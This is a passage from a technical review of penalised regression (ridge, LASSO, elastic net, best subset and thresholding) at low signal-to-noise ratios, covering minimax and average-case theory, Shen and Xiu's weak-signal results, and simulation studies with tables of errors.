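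When predictors are uncorrelated, the elastic net applies soft thresholding followed by shrinkage. Ghosh and colleagues analyse a version that applies these steps to each predictor's own covariance with the outcome. This is simpler than the usual elastic net, which fits all the predictors jointly. It may not be the best possible rule. Guo and colleagues proved that the lower bound is exact if no single coefficient is much stronger than z, but their proof does not identify a method that attains it.

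Best subset selection performs very badly at low and medium signal strength, where the ratio of its worst-case risk to the minimax risk grows without limit. Unlike thresholding, it must always keep k predictors, and it does not shrink them. With one useful predictor in a hundred and z = 0.5, it keeps the largest 1% of the estimates. Nearly all of these are noise, with an average squared size of about 8.4, so its error is about 35 times that of the zero forecast.

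### High signal: z well above √(log(p/k))

For strong signals the minimax risk is again 2(k/p) log(p/k) to a first approximation, and both hard and soft thresholding attain it. They differ in the next term. With ν = √(2 log(p/k)), the worst-case risk of hard thresholding is below this formula by about 2(k/p)ν√(2 log ν), the largest reduction any method can achieve. The reduction for soft thresholding is only 6(k/p) log ν. Ridge regression's risk is of a larger order.

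At high signal strength, hard thresholding performs best because bias is the larger part of the error and hard thresholding does not shrink the coefficients it keeps. Guo and colleagues proved this ranking for exactly uncorrelated predictors. For randomly drawn predictors, Ghosh and colleagues give only a first-order approximation, which does not rank the two methods.

The pattern also appears outside the limiting formulas. The table shows the percentage by which each method, with its best tuning, reduces the error in the coefficients relative to the zero forecast. The calculation follows the previous section, with one useful predictor in a hundred and all useful coefficients equal to z or −z.

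| z | Ridge | Soft thresholding (LASSO) | Soft thresholding, then shrinkage | Hard thresholding | Ideal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | nearly 0 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 62% | 62% | 65% | 73% |

At z = 1.5 the LASSO does worse than ridge regression, and the mixed rule beats both. At z = 4 further shrinkage no longer helps, so the mixed rule reduces to the LASSO. Hard thresholding is only slightly better than the LASSO at z = 4, but at z = 6 its error is about a quarter of the LASSO's. The worst-case comparison understates such differences because the worst case for hard thresholding lies near the threshold, where a little noise can determine whether a coefficient is kept or set to zero.

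### The best exponent in the penalty

Ridge regression and the LASSO are bridge estimators, which penalise the sum of |βⱼ|^q, with q = 2 for ridge and q = 1 for the LASSO. At q = 0 the penalty counts the nonzero coefficients, as in best subset selection. *Which bridge estimator is the best for variable selection?* (Wang, Weng and Maleki, 2017) compares all q ≥ 1 in problems where n, p and k grow in proportion, so the share of useful predictors stays fixed instead of tending to zero.

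When the noise is large, every bridge estimator has nearly the same error as the zero forecast, and the gain over that forecast is about A² times a constant that depends on q. The constant is largest for ridge (q = 2), where it equals 1. The formula gives 0.85 at q = 1.5, 0.39 at q = 1.25 and 0.014 at q = 1.1. The LASSO (q = 1) recovers practically none of the ridge gain, because its own gain is exponentially small in the noise variance, but a slightly smoother penalty recovers part of it.

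When the noise is very small, the LASSO is the best of these estimators, provided that the useful coefficients are not close to zero and there are enough observations. With 500 observations and 300 predictors, 15 of them useful, the formula gives the LASSO an average risk of about 0.23. All the estimators with q above 1 have a risk of about 2.5, the same as least squares when chance correlations between predictors are taken into account. This advantage is far larger than any that ridge regression has when the noise is large.

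*Does ℓₚ-minimization outperform ℓ₁-minimization?* (Zheng, Maleki and colleagues, 2015) covers exponents from 0 to 1. In this range, q = 0 does best when the noise is very small and q = 1 when it is very large. Part of the analysis relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Together, the two papers show that the best exponent moves from 0 toward 2 as the noise grows.

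For very sparse signals of fixed strength, Wang and colleagues derive the gain for each exponent q above 1. The best exponent moves gradually toward 1 as the strength rises. If all the useful coefficients have z = 1, an exponent of 1.5 gains about 14% more than ridge regression. At z = 1.5, an exponent of 1.25 gains nearly twice as much as ridge regression.

The best exponent also depends on how evenly the signal's strength is spread across the coefficients. *Low noise sensitivity analysis of Lq-minimization in oversampled systems* (2017) examines problems with little noise and more observations than predictors. If the coefficients take two values, ridge regression is best when the two are equal, and the best exponent moves toward 1 as one value becomes much larger than the other, though the LASSO is never the best choice in that example. Ridge regression can therefore be best even with strong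 signals, if the strength is spread evenly.

SLOPE, a more elaborate absolute-value penalty than the LASSO's, also does poorly when signals are weak. It replaces the LASSO's single penalty with a decreasing sequence, so that the largest coefficient receives the heaviest penalty. The 2024 note describes a proof that SLOPE attains the classical bound, with high probability, without knowing k. But *Does SLOPE outperform bridge regression?* (2019), also by Wang, Weng and Maleki, finds that in very noisy data SLOPE's gain over the zero forecast is exponentially small, like the LASSO's, and that ridge regression beats every version of SLOPE.

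The same ranking holds when the goal is to select predictors rather than to forecast. Wang and colleagues study a two-step method that estimates all the coefficients with a bridge estimator and then keeps the predictors whose estimates exceed a cutoff. They prove that when two estimators find the same share of the useful predictors, the one with the smaller first-step error keeps no more useless predictors than the other. Ridge regression is therefore the best first step in very noisy data, although it drops no predictors by itself. A weak signal still yields a poor selection, because no method in this setting can recover the useful predictors exactly.

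### How far the theorems reach

The minimax results describe a limit in which k/p tends to zero. Real problems can be far from that limit, so the ordering of the methods is more reliable than the numbers. The boundary √(log(p/k)) is only 2.1 with one useful predictor in a hundred and 3.7 with one in a million, so z can hardly be both large and well below it. With one in a hundred, the high-signal formula for hard thresholding has a first term of 9.2 × (k/p) and a correction of 9.0 × (k/p). Subtracting the correction would leave almost no error, whereas the direct calculation at z = 4 gives 5.6 × (k/p). At the same sparsity and z = 1.5, the recommended constants for the mixed rule would enlarge the surviving estimates by about 30% instead of shrinking them.

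Guo and colleagues leave open the case in which k/p stays fixed. Wang and colleagues cover it but compare bridge estimators only with one another. Shen and Xiu's theorems, discussed in the next section, average over the coefficients instead of taking the worst case.

All the results for random predictors also assume that the predictors are independent. Dicker points out that a forecaster who knew the correlations could remove them by transforming the predictors, but that when p is comparable to n, it may be impossible to estimate the correlations accurately enough. The transformation would also mix the coefficients, so a sparse problem might not stay sparse. Wang and colleagues report that their main conclusions held in simulations with correlated predictors.

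The main practical difficulty is choosing the penalty. The optimal tuning for each method depends on k, z or the noise variance, none of which the forecaster knows, and Guo and colleagues list data-driven tuning as an open problem. Ridge regression needs the least information, only the overall SNR, but even that is hard to estimate when signals are weak. Dicker shows that ridge regression with an estimated signal strength remains minimax if the SNR is much larger than 1/√n. With 500 observations, 1/√n is 0.045, and a population R-squared of 5% gives an SNR of 0.053, only slightly larger.

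## Average-case theory: ridge, LASSO and the forecast of zero when signals vanish

The minimax results describe the least favourable coefficients. Average-case theory instead treats the coefficients as random draws from some distribution and gives a method's error in a typical problem. For ridge regression, it gives this error exactly at any signal strength, even when there are as many predictors as observations.

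### The exact error of tuned ridge regression

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, wanted to explain why linear rules that keep every predictor work so well in tasks such as classifying documents by their words, where the predictors far outnumber the documents. They assume that each coefficient is an independent draw with mean zero and the same small variance, and let n and p grow in a fixed ratio. The best ridge penalty is then λ = p/SNR, the value found earlier for uncorrelated predictors. Write s for the SNR and g for p/n. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the expected squared forecast error with that penalty, in units of the noise variance, is

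½ [1 + (1 − 1/g)s + √((1 − (1 − 1/g)s)² + 4s)].

This reproduces the figures from Dicker's risk formula in the previous section. Dobriban and Wager also give a formula for correlated predictors, which matched their simulations in problems with as few as 16 predictors or 20 observations. Their theorem uses only the mean and variance of the coefficients, so it also holds if most coefficients are zero, although they call their model dense.

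As the signal vanishes, the error above the noise shrinks in proportion to s, and for small s it equals s whatever the ratio of p to n. That is also the zero forecast's error, so to a first approximation tuned ridge regression learns nothing. Expanding the formula one step further gives

1 + s − s²/g,

and the last term is what ridge regression gains over the zero forecast. It is proportional to the square of the signal, so halving the SNR cuts the gain to a quarter.

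When the signal is very strong and there are fewer predictors (p) than observations (n), the error approaches that of least squares, however the predictors are correlated. With more predictors than observations, the error keeps growing with the signal. If the predictors are also uncorrelated, ridge regression explains at most a share n/p of the variance. With 1,000 predictors and 500 observations, that is at most half, even if the data contain almost no noise. The LASSO can do much better than ridge when the strong signal is also sparse.

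Dobriban and Wager prove that the forecast error and coefficient error of tuned ridge regression move in opposite directions. When p = n and the noise variance is one, the forecast error multiplied by the total squared error in the coefficients always equals the expected sum of squared coefficients. Highly correlated predictors make forecasting easier because many different sets of coefficients give nearly the same forecast, which also makes it hard to tell which set is true.

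### Shen and Xiu's model of a weak signal

Dobriban and Wager did not study the LASSO, which has no closed-form solution. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu analyzed ridge and LASSO in the same model and compared each with the zero forecast. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in 2025. In August 2026 Xiu still listed it as one, with a revision requested, so details of the theorems may change.

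Shen and Xiu set each coefficient to zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise draw it from a distribution with mean zero and moderate tails, scaled so that the expected total strength does not depend on q. The problem is dense when q is near 1 and sparse when q is near 0, and q may shrink to zero as the sample size n grows. The number of useful predictors, k, is about pq, where p is the total number of predictors. The total strength τ, which is the SNR when every variance is 1, shrinks to zero, and p must grow at least in proportion to n. Predictors may correlate with one another and over time, and the noise may be autocorrelated or have unequal variances.

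Shen and Xiu call a signal weak if the zero forecast is close to the best possible forecast. They chose not to define a weak signal as one that no statistical test can detect, because predictors that are individually undetectable may still improve a forecast together.

Their assumptions also limit how fast the signal may shrink and how sparse it may be. The limit on sparsity requires the typical z² of a useful predictor, n × SNR/k, to tend to zero faster than 1/(log p)⁴. The model therefore excludes useful predictors that stand out from the noise, and covers only the low-signal case of the minimax theory. The signal can still be sparse, as long as there are enough useful predictors to keep each one weak.

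### Why the methods tie to first order

Shen and Xiu first prove that, when the noise is normal, the ratio of the zero forecast's excess error (its error above the noise) to that of the best possible forecaster tends to 1. The best possible forecaster knows the distribution of the coefficients and uses their posterior mean (their average value given the data).

The proof uses a standard identity that the expected squared error of the posterior mean equals the expected sum of squared coefficients minus the expected sum of squared posterior means. The first term is the zero forecast's error, so the zero forecast is nearly optimal if the posterior means are nearly zero. To show that they are, Shen and Xiu suppose the forecaster knows every coefficient but one, which can only help. The remaining coefficient has a tiny z, so the data contain almost no information about it and its posterior mean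 stays close to the prior mean of zero.

Ridge regression and the LASSO can both reproduce the zero forecast with a large enough penalty, so with ideal tuning their errors lie between the zero forecast's error and the best possible error. When those two errors are equal, all the methods tie. Standard theorems show that the LASSO's error tends to zero when k log p is small relative to n. That condition can hold in this model, but the zero forecast's error also tends to zero, so the theorems do not show which method is better.

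In a finite sample the tie is only approximate. With 500 observations, 300 predictors and a population R-squared of 5%, tuned ridge regression's error above the noise is about 92% of the zero forecast's. To compare the methods in the limit, Shen and Xiu subtract the zero forecast's error from each method's error and divide by (n/p) × SNR², the size of the ridge gain calculated above. A negative value means the method beats the zero forecast.

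### Ridge regression and interpolation

Let L be the ridge penalty as a multiple of its best value, p/SNR. With all variances equal to 1 and no correlations, the scaled difference tends to

1/L² − 2/L.

The one-coefficient arithmetic gives the same result. Keeping a small share c of every estimate changed the average risk by c² − 2cA, where A is the mean squared strength. A penalty of L times the best one corresponds to c of about A/L, so the change becomes A²(1/L² − 2/L). The 1/L² term comes from noise in the forecast, and the 2/L term comes from signal.

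| L (penalty relative to the best one) | Scaled difference from the zero forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.19 |

Ridge regression is worse than the zero forecast when L is below 0.5 and better at every larger value, but its advantage shrinks to zero as L grows. A penalty four times too large still keeps 44% of the largest possible gain, whereas one four times too small causes a loss eight times the size of the largest possible gain. The forecaster does not know the signal-to-noise ratio and so cannot calculate the best penalty directly, but another theorem, discussed in a later section, shows that cross-validation finds it in large samples.

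The result does not depend on the share of nonzero coefficients, q. Correlation among the predictors increases the best gain by a factor of θ₂, the average squared eigenvalue of their covariance matrix divided by the square of the average eigenvalue. If neighbouring predictors have a correlation of 0.5, those two places apart 0.25 and so on, θ₂ is 5/3. Persistence over time lowers the gain if both the predictors and the noise are persistent. If both have a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive observations, 0.25 between observations two periods apart and so on, the best penalty rises by a factor of 5/3 and the gain falls by 40%. Persistence in only one of them has no effect at this order.

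At L = 0 there is no penalty, and the scaled difference grows without bound. The estimator is then ordinary least squares when p is below n and ridgeless regression when p exceeds n. Ridgeless regression chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the sample perfectly. Earlier work had shown that it can forecast well when signals are strong, because choosing the smallest coefficients is a mild form of shrinkage, but this shrinkage is far too mild for a weak signal. Any other perfect fit has a larger sum of squared coefficients, and Shen and Xiu conclude that those fits fail as well, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the LASSO's counterpart to ridgeless regression.

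Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the exact risk of ridgeless regression for uncorrelated predictors. With 1,000 predictors, 500 observations and a population R-squared of 5%, its error above the noise is about 1.03 times the noise variance, nearly 20 times the zero forecast's. It beats the zero forecast only if the SNR exceeds p/(p − n), which is always more than 1, so the population R-squared must be above 50%.

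### The LASSO

For the LASSO, Shen and Xiu prove upper and lower bounds on the scaled difference from the zero forecast instead of an exact limit. The bounds depend on how much pure noise gets past the penalty, measured as the sum of squared excesses over the threshold among p estimates that contain only noise. If the penalty is such that this sum, suitably scaled, converges to a positive number, the scaled difference lies between two positive numbers with probability approaching one. Both numbers grow without limit as the penalty falls and shrink to zero as it rises. With a small penalty, the LASSO therefore does much worse than the zero forecast, and raising the penalty improves it only until it becomes the zero forecast.

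LASSO's losses relative to the zero forecast again come from the useless predictors it keeps, since the zero forecast also drops the useful ones. In an appendix, Shen and Xiu count how often LASSO keeps useless predictors and drops useful ones in simulated data with a population R-squared of 5%. Raising the penalty removes the useless predictors and improves the forecast, but by the time they are gone, most of the useful ones are gone too.

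They also report, but do not prove, that the elastic net does worse than ridge regression when signals are weak. Since the elastic net includes ridge regression as a special case, this must mean that adding an absolute-value penalty to the ridge penalty does not help. That fits the minimax theory, in which ridge regression alone is optimal at low signal strength.

### The out-of-sample R-squared that ridge regression can reach

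Dividing ridge regression's best gain by the variance of the outcome gives the out-of-sample R-squared that a forecaster can hope for:

out-of-sample R² ≈ (n/p) × θ₂ × (population R²)².

With uncorrelated predictors θ₂ is 1, so if n = p and the true R-squared is 5%, ridge regression achieves an R-squared of about 0.25%, a twentieth of what the true coefficients would explain. The rest is lost because the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients.

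The table compares this approximation, in brackets, with Dobriban and Wager's exact large-sample value for uncorrelated predictors.

| Population R-squared | p = 2n | p = n | p = n/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% (0.02%) | 0.04% (0.04%) | 0.33% (0.40%) |
| 5% | 0.12% (0.13%) | 0.24% (0.25%) | 1.7% (2.5%) |
| 20% | 1.8% (2.0%) | 3.4% (4.0%) | 14% (40%) |
| 50% | 11% (12.5%) | 19% (25%) | 45% (250%) |

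The approximation is good when A = n × SNR/p is small and poor in the lower right of the table, where A is large. A low R-squared alone therefore does not make a signal weak in Shen and Xiu's sense. With ten observations per predictor and an R-squared of 5%, A is 0.53 and ridge regression captures about a third of the available signal, so the zero forecast is far from optimal.

Such small gains are also hard to verify. With n = p and a true R-squared of 5%, ridge regression lowers the squared error on new observations by an average of 0.25% of the outcome's variance, but the standard deviation of this reduction across observations is about 10% of that variance. It therefore takes roughly 6,400 new observations for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. With a few hundred, a forecaster could easily see a negative out-of-sample R-squared from a method that beats the zero forecast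 on average, or a positive one from a method that does not.

Shen and Xiu nevertheless regard ridge regression's out-of-sample R-squared as a useful indicator of signal strength, since the formula ties it to the population value. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses data to address the same gap, calculating a lower bound on the true R-squared that holds with 95% probability. The paper applies the bound to 14 financial and economic series, using data from 1933 to 1989 to forecast 1990 to 2024. The bounds had a correlation of about 0.6 with ridge regression's out-of-sample R-squared.

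### "Never better" and the exponentially small gain

Guo and colleagues proved that soft thresholding with its best threshold beats the zero forecast in the low-signal case by an exponentially small amount. Shen and Xiu write that the LASSO does not outperform the zero forecast at any penalty. Both results are correct because they measure different things.

Shen and Xiu divide the difference by the size of ridge regression's gain, so anything much smaller disappears in the limit. In the earlier example with z = 0.5, soft thresholding gained less than a trillionth as much as ridge regression, so on this scale it ties with the zero forecast.

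Shen and Xiu's theorem also describes results that hold with probability approaching one, whereas Guo and colleagues study an expected error, which can include rare events. The weaker the coefficients, the higher the threshold must be before it helps. In the weak and dense case described earlier, at least one of the 300 estimates exceeds the required threshold in only about one sample in 160,000. The LASSO forecasts zero in all other samples, so its average advantage comes entirely from these rare ones. Shen and Xiu's assumptions make z shrink fast enough that such samples stop occurring in the limit.

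"Never better" is slightly stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem covers one sequence of penalties at a time, so it does not rule out that, in a given sample, a penalty chosen with hindsight could beat the zero forecast.

*Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* provides an independent check on the ridge result, because its minimax theory gives the same gain of A² per coefficient. Shen and Xiu's sparsity condition excludes the medium signals for which that paper found ridge regression far from optimal.

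### A single useful predictor

Shen and Xiu test whether that condition is essential by working out a case that violates it. There are as many predictors as observations, the predictors are exactly uncorrelated, and only one of them is useful, with a z of at most √(log n)/10. They prove that, in large enough samples, the LASSO is at least as bad as the zero forecast at every penalty simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, so the hindsight objection does not apply here.

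To prove this, let e₁ be the noise in the useful predictor's estimate, so its estimate is z + e₁. With many useless predictors, at least one almost always has an estimate larger than |e₁| + 2z in absolute value. If the threshold removes the useful predictor, the LASSO gains nothing over the zero forecast. If the threshold keeps it with the correct sign, the gain is at most z², the zero forecast's entire error. But the useless predictor's estimate then exceeds the threshold by more than z, which adds more than z² to the error. If the useful predictor is kept with the wrong sign, the useless one exceeds the threshold by more than 3z, and the LASSO does even worse.

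For ridge regression, Shen and Xiu show only that some penalty, chosen with hindsight, beats the zero forecast with probability at least one half. They call this a "non-negligible probability" of learning the signal, but it is close to one half. The exact probability is Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function, because multiplying the estimates by a small c lowers the total error if and only if the useful estimate has the same sign as its true coefficient. With n = 500, the largest z the result allows is 0.25, which gives a probability of 60%. If the forecaster has to use the penalty that is best on average, the probability falls to 55%.

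Ridge regression is so unreliable here because the signal is weak, not because it is sparse. If the useful predictors are uncorrelated, the probability that ridge beats the zero forecast at some penalty is Φ(√(n × SNR)), however many predictors share the signal. With 500 observations and a population R-squared of 5%, n × SNR is 26.3, so such a penalty exists in practically every sample, and the penalty that is best on average beats the zero forecast in about 99% of samples. In the single-predictor case, the R-squared is at most 0.012%.

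The bound on z also limits what the LASSO result shows. Noise alone would typically produce an estimate of around √(2 log n), about 14 times the largest z that Shen and Xiu allow. Even with a million observations, they allow a z of only 0.37. The result therefore does not cover a single useful predictor with a z of 2 or 3, which a forecaster might reasonably hope the LASSO would find. Shen and Xiu also simulated a signal with about six useful predictors out of 300 and a population R-squared of 5%, so that a typical z was about 2. In that simulation, the LASSO beat the zero forecast in more than half of the samples.

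### What the assumptions leave out

The theorems describe a limit that no real data set is close to. With p = n, they assume that the SNR is much larger than (log n)⁴/n^(1/3) and much smaller than 1/(log n)⁴. Read as plain inequalities, no SNR satisfies both conditions until n exceeds about 10⁴⁹. Shen and Xiu say such conditions are used in the proof but are not needed for the conclusion. The claim that the theory describes samples of a few hundred observations therefore rests on simulations and on agreement with formulas such as Dobriban and Wager's, not on the theorems.

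Problems with few predictors relative to the sample size also fall outside the model. With 10 predictors, 5,000 observations and an R-squared of 5%, A is about 26, and ordinary least squares recovers nearly all the signal. For the same reason, a large R-squared puts a problem outside the model unless p is many times n. In such problems, ridge regression and the LASSO can both beat the zero forecast comfortably, and their ranking again depends on how the signal is spread.

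The model also limits correlation among the predictors by requiring the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix to stay between two positive constants. The lower limit excludes predictors that nearly duplicate one another. The upper limit excludes a common factor that drives all the predictors, because the largest eigenvalue would then grow in proportion to p. Many economic data sets have such factors. If the outcome depends on the factor, a forecaster can estimate the factor from hundreds of predictors and then needs only one coefficient, so the signal may be much easier to learn than the formula suggests.

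The theory also assumes that the coefficients average zero, so the zero forecast is nearly optimal only for someone who has no idea of their signs. Suppose that all 300 predictors have the same positive coefficient, each with a z of 0.30, at a population R-squared of 5%. A forecaster who suspects this can add up the predictors and regress the outcome on the sum, which has a z of 5.1. That forecast would reach an out-of-sample R-squared of about 4.8%, twelve times what ridge regression gets by treating each coefficient as equally likely to be positive or negative.

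Shen and Xiu also assume that the predictors are normally distributed, which their proof for the LASSO needs, and that the relation between predictors and outcome stays the same in new data. The first assumption seems harmless, since their simulations with heavier-tailed predictors gave similar results. The second matters more for forecasts over time. If the coefficients drift, the attainable R-squared is lower than the formula gives, and a penalty that was best in the past may be too small for the future. One of their theorems, about adding many weak predictors to a few that may be strong, relaxes the assumption that every predictor is weak.

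## Simulations that vary the signal-to-noise ratio

The theorems in the last two sections describe what happens as samples grow without limit. Simulations show whether the methods rank the same way with a few hundred observations. The researcher picks the true coefficients, generates an outcome from them, fits each method and measures its error against the known truth. Averaging over many simulated samples can reveal gains in accuracy that would take thousands of new observations to detect in a real forecast.

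The studies below use "SNR" for three different quantities, so the same SNR can mean a weak signal in one study and a stronger one in another. Most use the ratio of variances defined earlier. One uses the ratio of standard deviations, so its SNR of 0.5 is a variance ratio of 0.25. Another uses z, the strength of a single coefficient. R-squared and z below follow the earlier definitions.

### The LASSO against best subset selection

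In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported simulations in which best subset selection consistently forecast better than the LASSO at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of about 2 to 10. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani repeated the simulations with SNRs from 0.05 to 6, which correspond to a population R-squared between 5% and 86%. They used four settings: 100 observations with 10 predictors, 500 with 100, 50 with 1,000, and 100 with 1,000. Ten predictors were useful in the last setting and five in the others. Neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0, 0.35 or 0.7. They chose each method's penalty or subset size using a separate validation sample as large as the training sample, and averaged the reported errors over ten repetitions.

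The LASSO had the smaller forecast error at low SNRs, and best subset selection did at high ones. With a correlation of 0.35 and the useful predictors next to one another, the two methods tied at an SNR of about 1.22 (a population R-squared of 55%) in the first setting and 0.42 (30%) in the second. The tie points are closer when measured by the strength of individual predictors. Allowing for the correlation, each useful predictor has a z of about 3.3 at the first tie and 4.3 at the second. The second z is higher because a useful predictor must be stronger to be distinguished from 95 useless ones than from five. With 1,000 predictors, best subset selection often failed to overtake the LASSO even at an SNR of 6, though a limit of three minutes of computing per subset size may have worsened its results.

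Hastie and colleagues explain the result through effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a method's fitted values follow the noise in the outcome. The LASSO's effective degrees of freedom equal the number of predictors it keeps on average. For best subset selection they can be far higher than the number of predictors kept, because the search through all subsets also adapts to the noise. That extra flexibility hurts prediction when the noise is large, but the LASSO's shrinkage does more harm when the noise is small. The relaxed LASSO, which can undo part of this shrinkage, performed best overall.

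With only 50 observations, every method had a negative out-of-sample R-squared at low SNRs. The validation sample was too small to reliably select the zero forecast.

The study did not test ridge regression, so it provides no direct evidence about that method. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that ridge regression beats both the LASSO and best subset selection at low SNRs.

### Adding ridge regression

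*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) includes ridge regression. Its motivating example has 40 observations and 60 predictors, five of which have a coefficient of 1. All pairs of predictors have a correlation of either 0 or 0.8. Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu chose the ridge and LASSO penalties with the smallest true error and averaged the results over ten samples. At an SNR of 0.5 (a population R-squared of 33%), ridge regression appeared to forecast best and best subset selection did poorly. The best LASSO models kept between 11 and 20 predictors on average, although only five mattered.

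They add that if no predictor matters, the best subset of size k has the largest error of any least-squares fit on k predictors, because it fits the noise most closely. To reduce this overfitting, they combine best subset selection with a ridge or LASSO penalty. At low SNRs, the combined method predicted about as well as the better of ridge regression and the LASSO, and it used fewer predictors than the LASSO.

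Their example is weak evidence for ranking ridge regression above the LASSO. When the predictors are uncorrelated, each useful one has a z of 2, and the one-coefficient arithmetic slightly favors the LASSO. With ideal penalties, the LASSO removes about 31% of the zero forecast's error and ridge regression removes 25%. That arithmetic leaves out chance correlations, which are substantial with 60 predictors and 40 observations. The example also measures error at the 40 observations used for fitting instead of at new ones. Either difference could have changed the order, and so could chance variation in the ten samples.

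Ghosh and colleagues ran a larger comparison to check their minimax theory, using 500 observations and independent predictors. The four settings had 12 or 35 useful predictors out of 500, or 25 or 68 out of 1,000, all with equal coefficients. They varied the noise, gave every method its ideal penalty and averaged over 150 samples. In every setting, ridge regression had the smallest error at low SNRs, their simplified elastic net at medium SNRs and the LASSO at high SNRs. Best subset selection took too long to compute at this size, so they tested it in smaller runs with 75 observations and 75 or 150 predictors. There it had the smallest error at very high SNRs but got worse quickly as the SNR fell.

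They measured the squared error in the coefficients relative to that of the zero forecast. With independent predictors, the methods rank the same by forecast error. Their SNR is z, so the same SNR can correspond to quite different levels of predictability. A z of 1 corresponds to a population R-squared of 2.3% with 12 useful predictors and 12% with 68.

### Weak signals with a cross-validated penalty

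A forecaster does not know the ideal penalty, so Shen and Xiu chose both penalties by ten-fold cross-validation in 1,000 simulated samples, each with 500 observations and 300 predictors. The predictors were moderately correlated with one another and persistent over time, and the noise variance differed between observations.

The table shows the difference between each method's error and the zero forecast's error, divided by (n/p) × SNR² as in the previous section. Negative values mean that the method beat the zero forecast.

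| Population R-squared | Share of coefficients nonzero | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Zero forecasts in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Ridge | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 97 |
| 5% | 20% | LASSO | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 360 |
| 5% | 80% | Ridge | −0.92 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 88 |
| 5% | 80% | LASSO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 400 |
| 50% | 20% | Ridge | −0.38 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0 |
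| 50% | 20% | LASSO | −0.51 | −0.41 | −0.33 | 0 |

At an R-squared of 5%, ridge regression beat the zero forecast in at least three quarters of samples. The LASSO's median gain over the zero forecast was exactly zero, partly because cross-validation often chose a penalty heavy enough to remove every predictor. When cross-validation chose a lighter penalty, the LASSO often did worse than the zero forecast. This happened even when 80% of the coefficients were zero, which should suit the LASSO better.

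The gains are small in absolute terms. Ridge regression's median of −0.50 corresponds to an out-of-sample R-squared of about 0.2%, roughly half of what is expected with the ideal penalty. The LASSO's upper quartile of 0.52 is a loss of about the same size. At a population R-squared of 50%, the LASSO does better than ridge regression and the gains are much larger. The medians correspond to an out-of-sample R-squared of about 35% for the LASSO and 25% for ridge regression.

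That reversal comes from a sparse design, in which about 60 useful predictors each have a typical z of 2.9. The table has no row for a strong, dense signal. The one-coefficient arithmetic suggests that ridge regression would still outperform LASSO in that case, because spreading the same signal strength over 240 predictors lowers the typical z to 1.4.

Shen and Xiu also ran simulations with sparser true models, in which 10%, 5% and 2% of the coefficients were nonzero. At an R-squared of 5%, these shares correspond to typical z values of about 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. At every level of sparsity, as the R-squared fell, the LASSO's scaled result worsened and ridge regression's improved, and ridge regression was ahead once the signal was weak enough. The scaling divides by the square of the SNR, which shrinks rapidly as the signal weakens, so ridge regression's gain in actual forecast accuracy still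 falls even though its scaled result improves.

Shen and Xiu found a similar pattern in nonlinear methods. At an R-squared of 5%, random forests, which average many decision trees grown on resampled data, beat the zero forecast in more than half of the samples. Boosted trees, which fit each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, did not. On average, the forests used all 300 predictors and the boosted trees used 27.9. They conjecture that boosting behaves like an absolute-value penalty, which earlier work on linear regression supports. At an R-squared of 50%, both kinds of tree clearly beat the zero forecast. In neural networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, a squared penalty on the weights usually beat the zero forecast at an R-squared of 5%, and an absolute-value penalty did notably worse.

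### Studies that seem to disagree

*High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) found little reason to prefer ridge regression for forecasting. The researchers compared seven methods in 2,394 scenarios with 100 to 300 observations and 500 to 4,000 predictors, of which 10, 20 or 40 were useful. They set the penalties by ten-fold cross-validation and averaged each result over 64 simulated data sets. With uncorrelated predictors, ridge regression performed about as well as the LASSO at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio and much worse in many scenarios at higher ones.

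The lowest SNR in this study corresponds to a population R-squared of 20%, and the others to 50%, 80% and 94%. Even at 20%, the ratio of predictors to observations leaves very little to gain. By Dobriban and Wager's formula, ideally tuned ridge regression improves on the zero forecast by at most 2.2% of the outcome's variance in any of these scenarios. That would reduce the root mean squared error, which the study reports, by only about 1%, so two methods that both do slightly better than the zero forecast would have almost the same reported error. Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues found small gains for ridge regression over the LASSO when the sample was small relative to the number of useful predictors, which is also where z is lowest.

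At higher SNRs, ridge regression is constrained by the n/p limit described in the previous section, which here ranges from 2.5% to 60% of the variance. The LASSO can exceed that limit because the useful predictors are strong and make up at most 8% of the total.

The same study replaced the simulated predictors with real gene-expression measurements from 594 samples from an ovarian cancer study and simulated only the outcome. In one scenario, where each gene with a nonzero coefficient was surrounded by highly correlated genes with zero coefficients, ridge regression's error fell by 25% compared with the uncorrelated design, while the other methods barely changed. A gene with a zero coefficient still helps predict the outcome if it is highly correlated with a gene that has a nonzero one, so the problem is denser than the number of nonzero coefficients suggests.

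Park and Stefanski (2026), in *Fractional Ridge Regression*, report that the LASSO and the adaptive LASSO, which penalises a coefficient less if its initial estimate is large, had the lowest test errors at low SNRs. Their simulations used the sample sizes and SNRs of Hastie and colleagues, with ten-fold cross-validation and 500 repetitions. They did not include ordinary ridge regression, so their findings do not contradict the ridge result. The other methods compared were two other penalties that spare large coefficients, best subset selection and their own new method.

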